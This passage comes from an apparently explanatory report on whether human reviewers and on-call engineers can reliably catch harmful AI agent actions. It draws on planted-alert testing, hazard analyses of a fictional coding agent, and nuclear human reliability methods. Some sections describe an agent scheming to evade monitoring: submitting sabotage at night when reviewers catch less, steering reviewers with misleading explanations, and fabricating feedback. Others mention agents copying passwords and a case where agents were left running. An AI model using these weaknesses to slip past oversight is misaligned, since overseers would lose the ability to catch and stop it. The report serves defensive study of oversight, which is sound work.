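| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 misses, a log would have shown that the reviewer went beyond the required check. Time spent was a better sign of whether the reviewer had fixed the defect than activity or confidence. Reviewers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so requiring reviews to last ten minutes would not necessarily help.

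After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they checked no more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Programming skill also seemed to help, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

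People may pay closer attention for a short time after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an obvious failure will not keep engineers careful for long when the next few changes are fine.

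People also struggle to judge shorter pieces of AI output. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a program's output breaks a stated rule, because they are much shorter than the program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged whether such assertions were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases.

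Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 out of five with no explanation to 4.25. This is worrying for any oversight process in which people read an AI's summary of what happened, as Anthropic's researcher does for most flagged sessions, because a wrong summary may leave the reader more confident than no summary would.

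Neither experiment measured how often engineers at an AI company miss problems. The tasks were short and the stakes low, and one of Dissanayake's participants said he would have checked more if the work had mattered. But two-thirds of the coding tasks and half of the assertions contained a defect, which should have made the defects easier to catch than rare ones. A developer that wants a miss rate for its own staff has to test them on the work they normally do.

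### Threat images and undercover testers

In a planted test, someone inserts a known problem into ordinary work to see whether people catch it. Airports have used such tests for years, and many countries require them to use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should call for a search, and the software then reveals that the image was planted. Under European rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

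The inserted images may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials that contained a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback after each, students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. Few other remedies have worked. In earlier studies, making people wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also worked but increased false alarms.

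In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted trials contained it. Planted tests may therefore train people to find the threats that the testers thought of but help little with others.

Planted tests can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 inserted images from a European airport. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems.

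Screeners at the airport caught 88% of inserted images. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones ((0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66), a miss rate of 18% instead of 12%. This is close to a worst case, because the raters had an hour's instruction in what to look for, and screeners at work may not notice the flaws.

Undercover tests gave a much worse result in the United States. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that Department of Homeland Security investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials later confirmed the figure to CNN. The sample was small, but bad luck can't explain the result. If screeners normally stopped even 15% of such attempts, they would have had less than a 1% chance of stopping three or fewer.

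The 88% and 4% catch rates conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of test. Threat image projection tests whether a screener recognises an object on a screen, while an undercover tester tests the whole checkpoint. The figures also come from different countries, and the undercover investigators were trying to beat the system, though they did not need much skill. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* cites the department's inspector general, who told Congress that the auditors had no specialised background or training and that failures often came from not following protocol.

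The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had been conducting its own undercover tests. When it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran the tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers nobody would recognise. Zenko adds that local testers may want their colleagues to pass, and sometimes warn them.

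The agency's records of projected images also had gaps. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results. Some new machines had run for an extended period with the tests switched off because the software was incompatible. The average score gave no information about those checkpoints.

### Testing the people who read alerts

An AI developer could plant alerts in the same way. A tester would take the record of an ordinary agent session and add a harmful action, such as copying passwords that the task did not require. Anthropic has made a few such sessions to test an automated monitor. To test people, the tester must put the altered session in their usual work queue during their normal shifts, including overnight ones.

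The tester also has to choose where to insert the session. If it enters before the monitor, the test covers the whole process, including any filter and AI summary. If it goes straight to the reviewer, a miss is clearly the reviewer's, but the test doesn't show whether a real attack would have reached her.

Where the test ends matters just as much. Marking an alert as suspicious does not stop an agent, so the tester should let the response continue until someone stops a run or decides not to. A dummy run would allow this without interrupting anyone's research. A few people outside the shift would need to know which alerts were planted so that they could call off the response if it went too far. For each alert, they would record when the engineer opened it, what she concluded, whom she called and when the run stopped. These records would show whether the engineer never looked, misjudged the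 session, or understood it but could not get anyone to act.

An engineer could catch every planted alert by escalating everything, so researchers also need to measure the false alarm rate, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell a real signal from a harmless one, from the criterion, how much evidence she needs before she reports it. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real signals she reports, F is the share of harmless ones she reports, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

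Suppose one engineer escalates 90% of planted attacks and 30% of harmless alerts, while another escalates 70% and 5%. Their sensitivities are about 1.8 and 2.2, so the second engineer is better at telling attacks from harmless alerts even though she catches fewer attacks. She needs permission to escalate when she is less sure, while her colleague may need training or clearer information. Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity or willingness to escalate changes during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may also stop looking at the display for a while.

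Planted alerts can lead staff to suspect that a real alert is a drill, a problem that threat images mostly avoid because the airport software reveals at once that an image was a test. An engineer who suspects a drill may close the alert or wait to see whether anyone reacts. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June 2026 when the agents were taking a test that was supposed to involve hacking, and regular drills could give people another innocent explanation for a real attack. Staff therefore have to treat every alert as real until the tester says otherwise.

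### How many planted alerts are enough

A perfect score on a short test proves less than most people expect. If reviewers miss a share m of planted alerts, and each alert is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in n alerts is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 alerts and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the reviewers' miss rate is about 4.9%. The reviewers may be much better than that, but the test is too small to show it. To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence level, the developer needs 299 successes in a row, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is just over 298.

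| Planted alerts | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |
| 473 | 1 | Just under 1% |

Even a good team would probably fail the 299-alert test. Reviewers whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, have only a 22% chance of catching all 299. A developer also can't keep testing until it gets a perfect run, because the calculation assumes that the developer fixed the number of alerts beforehand and counted every result.

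The alerts must also be independent. If six engineers read ten alerts each, and each engineer would either catch all ten or miss all ten, the 60 results count as only six. The upper bound on the share of engineers who would miss such an attack is then 39%. Real engineers are less consistent than that, so the right figure lies between 39% and the figure for 60 independent results. Using 60 slightly altered copies of one attack causes a similar problem, because an engineer who knows the trick will catch them all.

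Recognisable tests also shrink the sample. If engineers could tell that 20 of the 60 alerts were artificial, perhaps because the session did not appear in another database, only 40 results are evidence of how they handle real alerts, and the bound rises to 7.2%. More alerts can make up for that loss, but not for testing the wrong attacks. After 299 successes with stolen passwords, a developer still would not know whether its reviewers could spot an agent quietly spoiling a safety experiment. Similarly, HSToday reports that one of the TSA's two testing offices chose scenarios largely by professional judgement, without using the agency's own assessment of the risks.

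A developer that wants quick results also has to plant so many attacks that they stop being rare. According to Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6, one of its researchers read about 20 full transcripts a week. Adding one planted transcript a week would keep attacks to about 5% of what she read, but reaching 299 would take almost six years. Adding ten a week would take 30 weeks, but a third of the transcripts she read would then contain an attack. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare, so the researcher might catch a much larger share of attacks during the test than she would in a normal week.

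The developer could avoid this mismatch by running the tests permanently. Reviewers would then always work with the higher rate of problems, so the tests would measure their normal performance, at least for attacks that resemble the planted ones. The safety case would have to make continued testing a condition of its claim. It would also have to account for changes at the company, which after 30 weeks may have a new model, a new monitor and different people on the night shift.

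Showing that a human step fails takes far fewer tests than showing that it works, and a developer could do it in a week. If reviewers miss seven of the first ten planted alerts, the 95% lower bound on their miss rate is about 39%, so a safety case that assumes they catch nearly everything is wrong.

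## Interviews and hazard models: finding the gap before an accident

A developer has to know which human step to test before it can plant an alert, and if someone misses the alert, the developer may still not know why. The people who do the work can often explain both, if someone asks in a way that lets them answer honestly. Analysts also model how one person's work depends on another's, which can expose problems that no single engineer can see. Both methods can be used before an accident happens. IOGP's *Learning from normal work guidance published* says that workers at oil and gas producers overcome difficulties every day without incident, and that companies can learn from how they do it.

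### Asking people to show their work

In a walkthrough, someone goes through their own job step by step, thinking aloud, while an analyst who does not do that job watches. NHS England's *A brief guide to walkthrough analysis* (2022) divides the exercise into four steps: define the process, split it into tasks, walk through it with a user, and summarise what needs redesigning and what already works well. The analyst can interrupt at any point to ask why the person did something or whether there is another way to do it.

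The oil and gas industry calls a similar exercise a walk-through talk-through. HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, which reproduces guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, tells the demonstrator to include every step, such as pressing a switch or walking across the site to fetch a tool. An on-call engineer demonstrating her response to a 2 a.m. alert might show that she sees it on her phone, has to log in on her laptop before she can open the agent's transcript, and keeps the security lead's number on a sticky note because the official rota is out of date. The written procedure might reduce all of this to "review the alert". NHS England lists sticky notes among the signs of a poorly designed tool.

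HPOG suggests arranging the results as a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal down into operations and records their order and the conditions they need. The analyst then asks what people will do when a condition is missing. For example, if stopping a run requires the security lead's agreement, the analyst asks what the engineer will do when the lead doesn't answer the phone. HPOG also warns against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act immediately. A safety case that gives full credit to a person reading alerts makes all three assumptions.

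Interviews can cover more because the analyst can ask about many shifts at once. "Do you follow the procedure?" is easy to answer with a yes. In *Learning from normal work*, Nazaruk (2022) suggests "Tell me about situations when you need to deviate from procedures", which assumes that such situations exist, so the engineer does not have to admit to them unprompted. Nazaruk's examples of what varies from day to day are ordinary: less time than planned, a colleague off work, the right tool missing. With HPOG's template, the analyst asks what made a task difficult and how the worker adapted, and the two then choose the three steps where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

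Nazaruk arranges such methods in order of increasing insight, from a quick conversation to a learning team, which is a group of people who were involved in an event or know something useful about it. *Guidelines for successful Learning Teams*, from the New Zealand energy company Contact, recommends them both after things go well and after they go wrong. For an AI developer, a learning team might include the engineer who read an alert, the person who wrote the monitor's rules and the security lead. At OpenAI, the people leading the response on 5 July might have learned from such a conversation about the agents' message board, which colleagues had already seen.

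### Blame, managers and careful answers

An engineer who says she muted a noisy channel is admitting to what HPOG calls a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule. HPOG adds that violations are usually well-meant and rarely malicious, but if she expects the admission to appear in her next performance review, her safest answer is still to recite the procedure. Fear of blame therefore makes work as disclosed look like work as prescribed, and the analyst reports that there is no gap.

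A manager in the room makes this worse, even if the manager means well, because the person asking about shortcuts also sets the deadlines that cause them. NHS England distinguishes a walkthrough from a leadership walkaround, in which leaders listen to staff concerns more generally. A walkaround may be worth doing, but it does not take anyone through the task in detail, so an executive who hears few complaints has learned little about whether staff read alerts.

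Contact says that learning teams produce better results than traditional investigations because they do not focus on blame. That is a company's opinion of its own method, and it gives no comparison. The reasoning is still sound, and it suggests that an interviewer should come from outside the team's chain of command, agree beforehand who will see the answers, and speak to several people separately. People may also exaggerate problems in interviews, since a team that wants more staff has a reason to describe its workload as impossible. Logs can settle some questions, such as how many alerts arrived on a given night.

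Even honest people cannot report everything they do, because many habits are automatic. Someone who is thinking aloud for an observer also probably works more slowly and carefully than usual. NHS England concedes that a walkthrough does not show real behaviour and recommends combining it with observation. It also notes that analysts may not get access during busy periods, which are when a reviewer is most likely to skip or rush steps. A walkthrough during a quiet period can therefore reveal that a step is impossible, but it is weak evidence that people carry out the step when they are busy.

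### What developers leave unspecified

Outsiders usually cannot interview a developer's staff, but they can check whether the developer's published rules would work if everyone followed them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three safety engineering methods to a coding agent used inside a fictional frontier AI company. They based the company on public documents, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave it the usual safeguards: monitoring, code review, access limits and a way to report problems. They asked how staff could still lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

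They chose not to use more familiar techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to parts that failed. Control over an agent might weaken gradually without any part failing, and there may be no single event to trace back from.

Carlucci and colleagues first used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a plan before anyone examines the running system. They combined safety frameworks, risk reports and laws into one description of how the company controls its agents. For each control action, they asked who takes it, what it acts on and how that person finds out whether it worked. Where the sources gave no answer, they marked it as missing rather than guessing.

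This produced about 50 questions about completeness and consistency. Many concern numbers, such as whether a 30-minute delay before human review is short enough for an agent that acts in seconds. The most troubling are four control actions for which the sources name nobody responsible:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter;
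- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when staff lose confidence in it;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires risk assessments and incident reports. The reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. When no one has been assigned responsibility for pausing a model, the gap matters most to the engineer who gets an alert at two in the morning and may not know whom to call.

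The sources also describe four automated barriers, including sandboxes (restricted environments for running an agent) and lists of commands the agent may use without asking permission. They do not identify who writes the policies for these barriers. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so they could approve many small relaxations of a policy without anyone assessing the total effect.

Carlucci and colleagues can support the claim that nobody is named as able to pause a model already in use. Their broader claim is less secure. They write that a named executive can expand the use of a model, by allowing it before a full audit, while no counterpart can reduce it, but their table gives the same executive decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

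Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that these people are missing in practice. A developer may have assigned all of these jobs without publishing the fact, and could then answer an auditor's question in a sentence. If the company needs a week to find out who can pause the model, the auditor has found a more serious problem than unpublished information.

### The stop order that comes too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works back from the losses a company wants to avoid to the decisions that could cause them. Analysts list the losses and the hazardous states that lead to them, then draw who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, taken when it does harm, too early or too late, or too short or too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe action.

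In the model by Carlucci and colleagues, a safety and security team can stop an agent. The team might never do so, might stop an agent that is working normally, or might stop it after it has already done damage. They trace the late stop to four kinds of cause:

1. Staff recognise the danger, but the company's approval process takes too long.
2. The warning exists, but it waits in a queue or gets lost on the way to the team.
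3. The warning reaches the team among so many routine messages that nobody finds it.
4. Other automated systems have already picked up the agent's harmful output, so stopping the agent no longer stops the harm.

Each cause needs a different remedy. The company would address the first by giving the on-call engineer authority to stop a run, the second by speeding up monitoring, and the third by reducing false alarms. None of these would help with the fourth, which would require the company to hold back the agent's changes until someone had checked them. The fourth case would be recorded as a success in a planted test that ends when the agent stops.

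The underlying requirement is a sum of delays:

time to detect + time to review + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

In the invented company, a person sees a suspicious interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. The on-call engineer then has 15 minutes to read and escalate the alert, which brings the total to 45 minutes, as long as Knight Capital's faulty code took to do its damage. The delay could be much longer if the agent works on its own for a whole day and monitoring begins only when the session ends. A harmful action in the first hour of an eight-hour session would then go unseen for at least seven hours.

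STPA can generate more scenarios than anyone can use. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model produce about 250, checked them, and had another instance of the model group them into 35 types. They warn that this process may have skewed which scenarios they considered, so the list contains candidates and may have gaps. It includes some scenarios that a company's own staff might hesitate to raise, such as an engineer who knows she should stop an agent but expects to suffer personally for doing so.

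### How FRAM models ordinary work

Analysts use STPA to examine how a control action could go wrong, and Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine whether harm could arise even if every safeguard works roughly as intended. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020) traces the method's development to dissatisfaction with deterministic and probabilistic accounts of complex systems. FRAM starts from the premise that success and failure both come from the adjustments people make to get the work done. These adjustments usually succeed, but occasionally they combine into an accident.

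A FRAM analyst divides work into activities called functions, such as "review a code change", and describes each by up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for reviewing a code change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A developer submits a change |
| Output | The result | Approved code enters the shared codebase |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The automated tests are working |
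| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | The reviewer's time |
| Control | What regulates how people carry it out | The rules on which changes need review |
| Time | Any limit on when or how long | The date of the next release |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as any aspect of the other except its output. The analyst then considers how the precision and timing of each output vary on normal days, and traces that variation through the couplings. Hollnagel uses "resonance" to mean several ordinary variations reinforcing each other and producing an outcome that none would have produced alone.

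Carlucci and colleagues describe the coding agent and its surroundings with six functions. Four are activities whose variation they study, and the other two are background conditions.

| Function | Who or what carries it out | Couplings to other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with an agent | Developer | Sends tasks and approvals to the agent, and proposed changes to code review |
| Generate and run code | AI agent | Sends code and an explanation to the developer, and logs to monitoring |
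| Integrate changes | Automated tests and a human reviewer | Supplies the codebase that the agent reads for its next task, and deployed code to monitoring |
| Monitor agents | AI monitors and a human analyst | Sends a risk score to code review |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Supplies computing power and access to the agent, and logging tools to monitoring |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Sets the rules and limits for all four activities above |

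Their analysis builds on three features of this map. Code review is where a single decision depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's explanation, the review rules and the monitor's score. Policies affect all four activities, so a weak policy weakens several safeguards. Monitoring runs after the agent's session, so the score may reach the reviewer after the code is merged.

The FRAM model also has no function for investigating an alert or stopping an agent, and the only output of monitoring is a score for code reviewers. The model therefore does not include the late stop that STPA identified, although stopping an agent is one of the human steps a safety case would depend on most.

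### Drift, step by step

Carlucci and colleagues call their first pattern correlated control drift. They give no timetable or quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented.

1. Developers complain that the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. The policy team grants exceptions, each of them sensible, and the agent can now do more without asking.
2. The monitor produces too many false alarms. The team deletes rules that have never caught anything, which shortens the analyst's queue but also means that some kinds of misbehaviour no longer raise an alert.
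3. The agent gets faster, and the number of changes rises from 40 a week to 120. The review rules stay the same. A reviewer with ten hours a week now has five minutes for each change, where she used to have fifteen.
4. The company upgrades the agent's model but leaves its standing instructions as they were.
5. The agent proposes a change with a dangerous flaw. Its permissions allow it, no monitoring rule covers it, and the reviewer, who has received no warning, spends her five minutes and approves.

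Nobody broke a rule, and every adjustment had a good reason. Dekker described this drift in aviation, but here the same pressures act on several safeguards at once. If permissions, monitoring and review each miss 10% of dangerous changes independently, one in a thousand gets through all three. If drift raises each miss rate to 30%, 27 in a thousand get through. Even more get through if the safeguards weaken at the same times. Suppose each misses 10% in quiet weeks and 50% in busy ones, and half the weeks are busy. Each still misses 30% on average, but 63 in a thousand dangerous changes get through all three.

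A company could confirm or rule out this pattern by counting permission exceptions and changes per reviewer over a year. Published evidence is mixed and suggests that some safeguards can tighten while others loosen. Anthropic's staff have let agents work with fewer approvals, which fits the pattern. But its monitoring flagged far more actions for Opus 4.6 than in 2025, although a researcher read only a few of the transcripts in full.

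Carlucci and colleagues left reviewers' time out of the model on the grounds that it is always available, yet their account of drift depends on reviewers having too little of it. Including it would have strengthened the pattern, because the coupling between the number of changes and the reviewer's time is the part a company could measure most easily.

The second pattern, which they call model swap discontinuity, happens suddenly, when a company replaces the agent's model but staff have tuned the monitors to the old model's behavior. This should be easier to manage than drift because the company knows the date of the change and can retest its monitors and reviewers beforehand. A planted test run on the old model a month earlier is weak evidence about the new one.

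In codebase saturation, the agent writes code, the developer submits it, a reviewer accepts it, and the agent reads it when starting its next task. After some months, the agent has also written much of the documentation and many of the tests. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, its tests will probably miss that flaw too, and code reviewers will come to see its way of doing things as normal. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case described a similar future in which nobody understands the codebase, but in codebase saturation the checks also change.

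In rationale-anchored review, the reviewer receives the agent's explanation along with its code. The reviewer reads that a security check was redundant, looks at the code with this in mind, and confirms that the agent did what it said. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. They offer no measurements, but in experiments by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, poor explanations raised programmers' confidence, which gives the claim some support. A developer could test for this pattern with little effort by hiding the explanation from half of its reviewers until they had written down their own view of the change.

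Carlucci and colleagues also drafted and rejected two other patterns, one because the safeguards they assumed made it unrealistic and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. These rejections are reassuring because the method would be of little use if it accepted every story.

### From public documents to an intensive-care ward

Hollnagel designed FRAM to describe work as done, which requires contact with the people who do it. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents and say they modelled work as imagined. Some of those documents do describe real habits. Anthropic, for example, admits that users approve many changes automatically. But the four patterns remain hypotheses about what could happen in a company structured like the one in the model, and nobody has shown whether or how often they occur.

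*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) shows how much access adds. It models how staff give drugs and fluids into patients' veins on a 20-bed intensive-care unit in the English Midlands. The research team included practising clinicians from the unit and met about once a month between September 2018 and May 2019. The clinicians demonstrated the pumps and took the rest of the team on two walks through the process. The model has 38 functions for this one kind of task, compared with six for the whole coding-agent system.

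The team learned from this contact why nurses depart from the rules. Policy calls for a second nurse to check an infusion before it starts. On the unit, nurses sometimes skip the check, do it together when it should be independent, or do it after the infusion has begun. One reason is that the rules conflict. A nurse should not leave her patient, but must leave him to check a colleague's infusion. An analyst reading both policies might notice the conflict, but would not learn how nurses resolve it.

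The nurses decide how thoroughly to check by judging the risk. If the drug is dangerous or a colleague seems new or stressed, the checking nurse insists on a thorough check, and a nurse who feels uneasy about her own infusion asks for one. An experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug may get only a brief confirmation, which meets the requirement without much scrutiny. The earlier counts of signatures and errors could not show this reasoning. Knowing it, a safety analyst can see that the check is weakest when both nurses feel comfortable and are wrong.

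The same study shows what can go wrong when designers rely on the written rule. A prescription is supposed to come before the drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order aloud and write it down afterwards. Furniss and colleagues point out that software that blocked every drug until someone entered a prescription could be disastrous for a patient who needs treatment at once. Similarly, an AI company that blocked every unapproved action by its on-call engineers might prevent one of them from cutting off a dangerous agent while the approver was asleep.

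Furniss and colleagues relied mainly on what clinicians told each other, with no systematic observation, so their study was still not a direct record of work as done. One nurse also contributed more than the other clinicians. The team writes that staff may feel some discomfort in admitting to workarounds, such as using an infusion site that shows early signs of infection. The study explains why a double-check turns into a formality, but the team did not try to count anything, so a safety case would need other evidence of how often this happens.

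### Objections to FRAM

Different analysts may draw different maps of the same work. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this for all three methods, and Furniss and colleagues expect it wherever a system is complex. *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM* suggests that one reason may be the method's flexibility, which may contribute to uneven use. Some people use it to build simulations, while others use it to write a reflective account. A standard format would make the differences easier to see, but it would not make analysts agree.

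Defenders reasonably answer that FRAM puts an analyst's judgements on the page, where others can challenge them. A reader can see that the coding-agent model has no function for stopping an agent, but could not see the same omission in an expert's overall impression. Separate studies have also reached similar conclusions. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a Dutch study of double-checks, attributes skipped or superficial checks to time pressure, interruptions and a mismatch of resources, which overlap with the reasons in the English unit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the English team knew of the Dutch work and cites it.

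Validating a FRAM model is harder. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, noted a lack of formal testing, although the method was popular and about two decades old. They set out to examine one model, of a driver overtaking another car. A FRAM model can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because nearly everything in it connects to everything else. To test one properly, analysts would have to write down which safeguards they expect to weaken, then check those predictions against a year's records.

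The Hugging Face breach is a rough test of the work by Carlucci and colleagues, published in June 2026, shortly before the breach became public. Using STECA, they had found that nobody was named as responsible for pausing a model, and OpenAI later had to define who may pause a run. Using STPA, they had identified the risk of stopping a model too late, and OpenAI's responders began stopping runs hours after the alert of 19 July. The FRAM patterns fit less well, since the central mistake in June was that staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. Even the closer matches call for some caution, because a list of 35 causes will match something in most incidents, and because these agents were taking a test, which is outside the coding work that the hazard model describes.

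The time a study takes also matters, because AI companies change quickly. A FRAM study of insulin treatment, *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*, found the method useful but lengthy and specific to its setting. The intensive-care team met over about nine months. A developer that took as long might finish its analysis after it had replaced the agent and the monitor. It would do better to study one step, such as the night-time response to alerts, and repeat the exercise after each large change.

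Perhaps the most serious objection to using FRAM for AI is that it does not account for a deliberate adversary. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that an agent which adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes during the day and 40% at night, and a fifth of changes arrive at night. They would catch 80% of accidental flaws overall, but an agent that had learned the pattern would submit its sabotage at night, when reviewers catch only 40%.

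Carlucci and colleagues reply that none of their four patterns requires bad intentions, so the patterns matter whether or not an agent is scheming. Their method, FRAM, may also be useful for analysing agents that do scheme. Furniss and colleagues mention a 2009 study that used it to look for weaknesses and opportunities between opponents in a war game. An analyst could similarly ask, at each coupling, what an agent would gain from a late score or a tired reviewer. STPA already allows for such questions, since its list of causes includes fabricated feedback and an agent that takes evasive action just before it is stopped.

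## Numerical estimates: how nuclear safety cases count on human action

Nuclear operators have to argue that particular people will act in time, and often have to estimate the chance that they will fail to. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats each such action as a claim that needs its own evidence. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), describes the evidence they should look for.

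### An operator's action as a claim

ONR expects a company to first identify every human action that can affect safety, whether in normal operation, a fault or a severe accident. People can leave a hidden defect during maintenance, start an accident, or fail to respond to one. The search also covers engineers, managers and directors who never touch the equipment. At an AI company, an engineer who deletes a monitoring rule has made an error similar to a maintenance error, because nobody may notice until an agent does what the rule would have caught.

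For each action, the company specifies what the action must achieve and who does it, when, where and how. It then analyses the task, in more depth for more important actions. ONR calls an action "substantiated" when evidence shows that it is feasible and reliable enough. Substantiating human actions was one of five parts of ONR's human factors work when it assessed the design of the UK EPR reactor.

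Under ONR's safety principles, a safety case for an existing plant can claim an operator's action only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The operator has enough time.
- She has adequate information to diagnose the fault.
- Written procedures exist, and the company can assure compliance with them.
- She has had suitable training.

For an alert at two in the morning, a developer with a written procedure and a training course would still have to show that fifteen minutes is soon enough, that the engineer's screen lets her tell password theft from routine maintenance, and that staff actually follow the procedure.

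ONR wants the analysis to cover tasks "as they are undertaken rather than as they might be imagined". It gives more weight to a walkthrough of the real plant than to a tabletop discussion with drawings, and it suggests highly realistic trials for actions that are new, complex and important. It is wary of relying on operating records alone because they may understate how often people fail.

ONR also wants companies to rely on people as little as they can and to justify any reliance that remains. By ONR's standards, a system that pauses a run automatically and leaves a person to decide whether to restart it would probably be better than OpenAI's 30-minute limit for its responders. Automatic pausing would interrupt more harmless research, and the restart would still depend on human judgement, but a dangerous agent would no longer keep running because an engineer was asleep.

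Some companies try to avoid this analysis by assuming a pessimistic failure rate for their staff. They may even assume that people always fail and show that the plant would still meet its risk target. ONR tells inspectors to be cautious about both arguments. A pessimistic number does not show that the action is possible at all, and a company that assumes its staff will fail has little reason to make their work easier. ONR also does not accept that an action needs less analysis because people will rarely have to perform it. Such an action needs more analysis, because staff will be unfamiliar with it. Stopping a dangerous agent is likely to be one of these rare, unfamiliar actions.

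ONR recommends keeping a schedule of every human action that the safety case claims. The schedule can list the equipment, instructions, training and people that each action depends on. A company that wanted to replace its alert software could then look up which claims the change might affect.

### From a task to a probability

Human reliability analysis is the study of how people might fail at a task and, where a safety case needs a number, how likely they are to fail. One long-established method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, developed for American reactors. The analyst visits the plant, talks through the job with the people who do it, and breaks it into steps. The calculation for one step might then go as follows:

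1. The analyst looks up a base probability of error. Swain and Guttmann's general figure for leaving something out or doing it wrongly is 0.003, or three times in a thousand.
2. She adjusts it for conditions such as stress, poor displays or inexperience. If she judges that these make the error five times as likely, the probability rises to 0.015.
3. She allows for dependence, the degree to which one person's failure makes another's more likely. If a colleague is supposed to catch the error but would miss it half the time, 0.0075 remains.
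4. She allows for recovery. An alarm that reveals the error in time on nine occasions out of ten leaves 0.00075.

Only the 0.003 comes from the handbook, and the other figures are invented. In practice the analyst would repeat this for each step and combine the results in a tree of possible successes and failures.

The handbook's error probabilities look somewhat more precise than they are. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, acknowledge that most of them come from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. The ranges around them are subjective judgements rather than statistical confidence limits. Most of the figures concern people following rules. Bell and Swain had relatively little information on mistakes in interpreting a situation or deciding what to do, yet interpreting and deciding are most of what an engineer does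 when she reads an alert.

### When two people fail together

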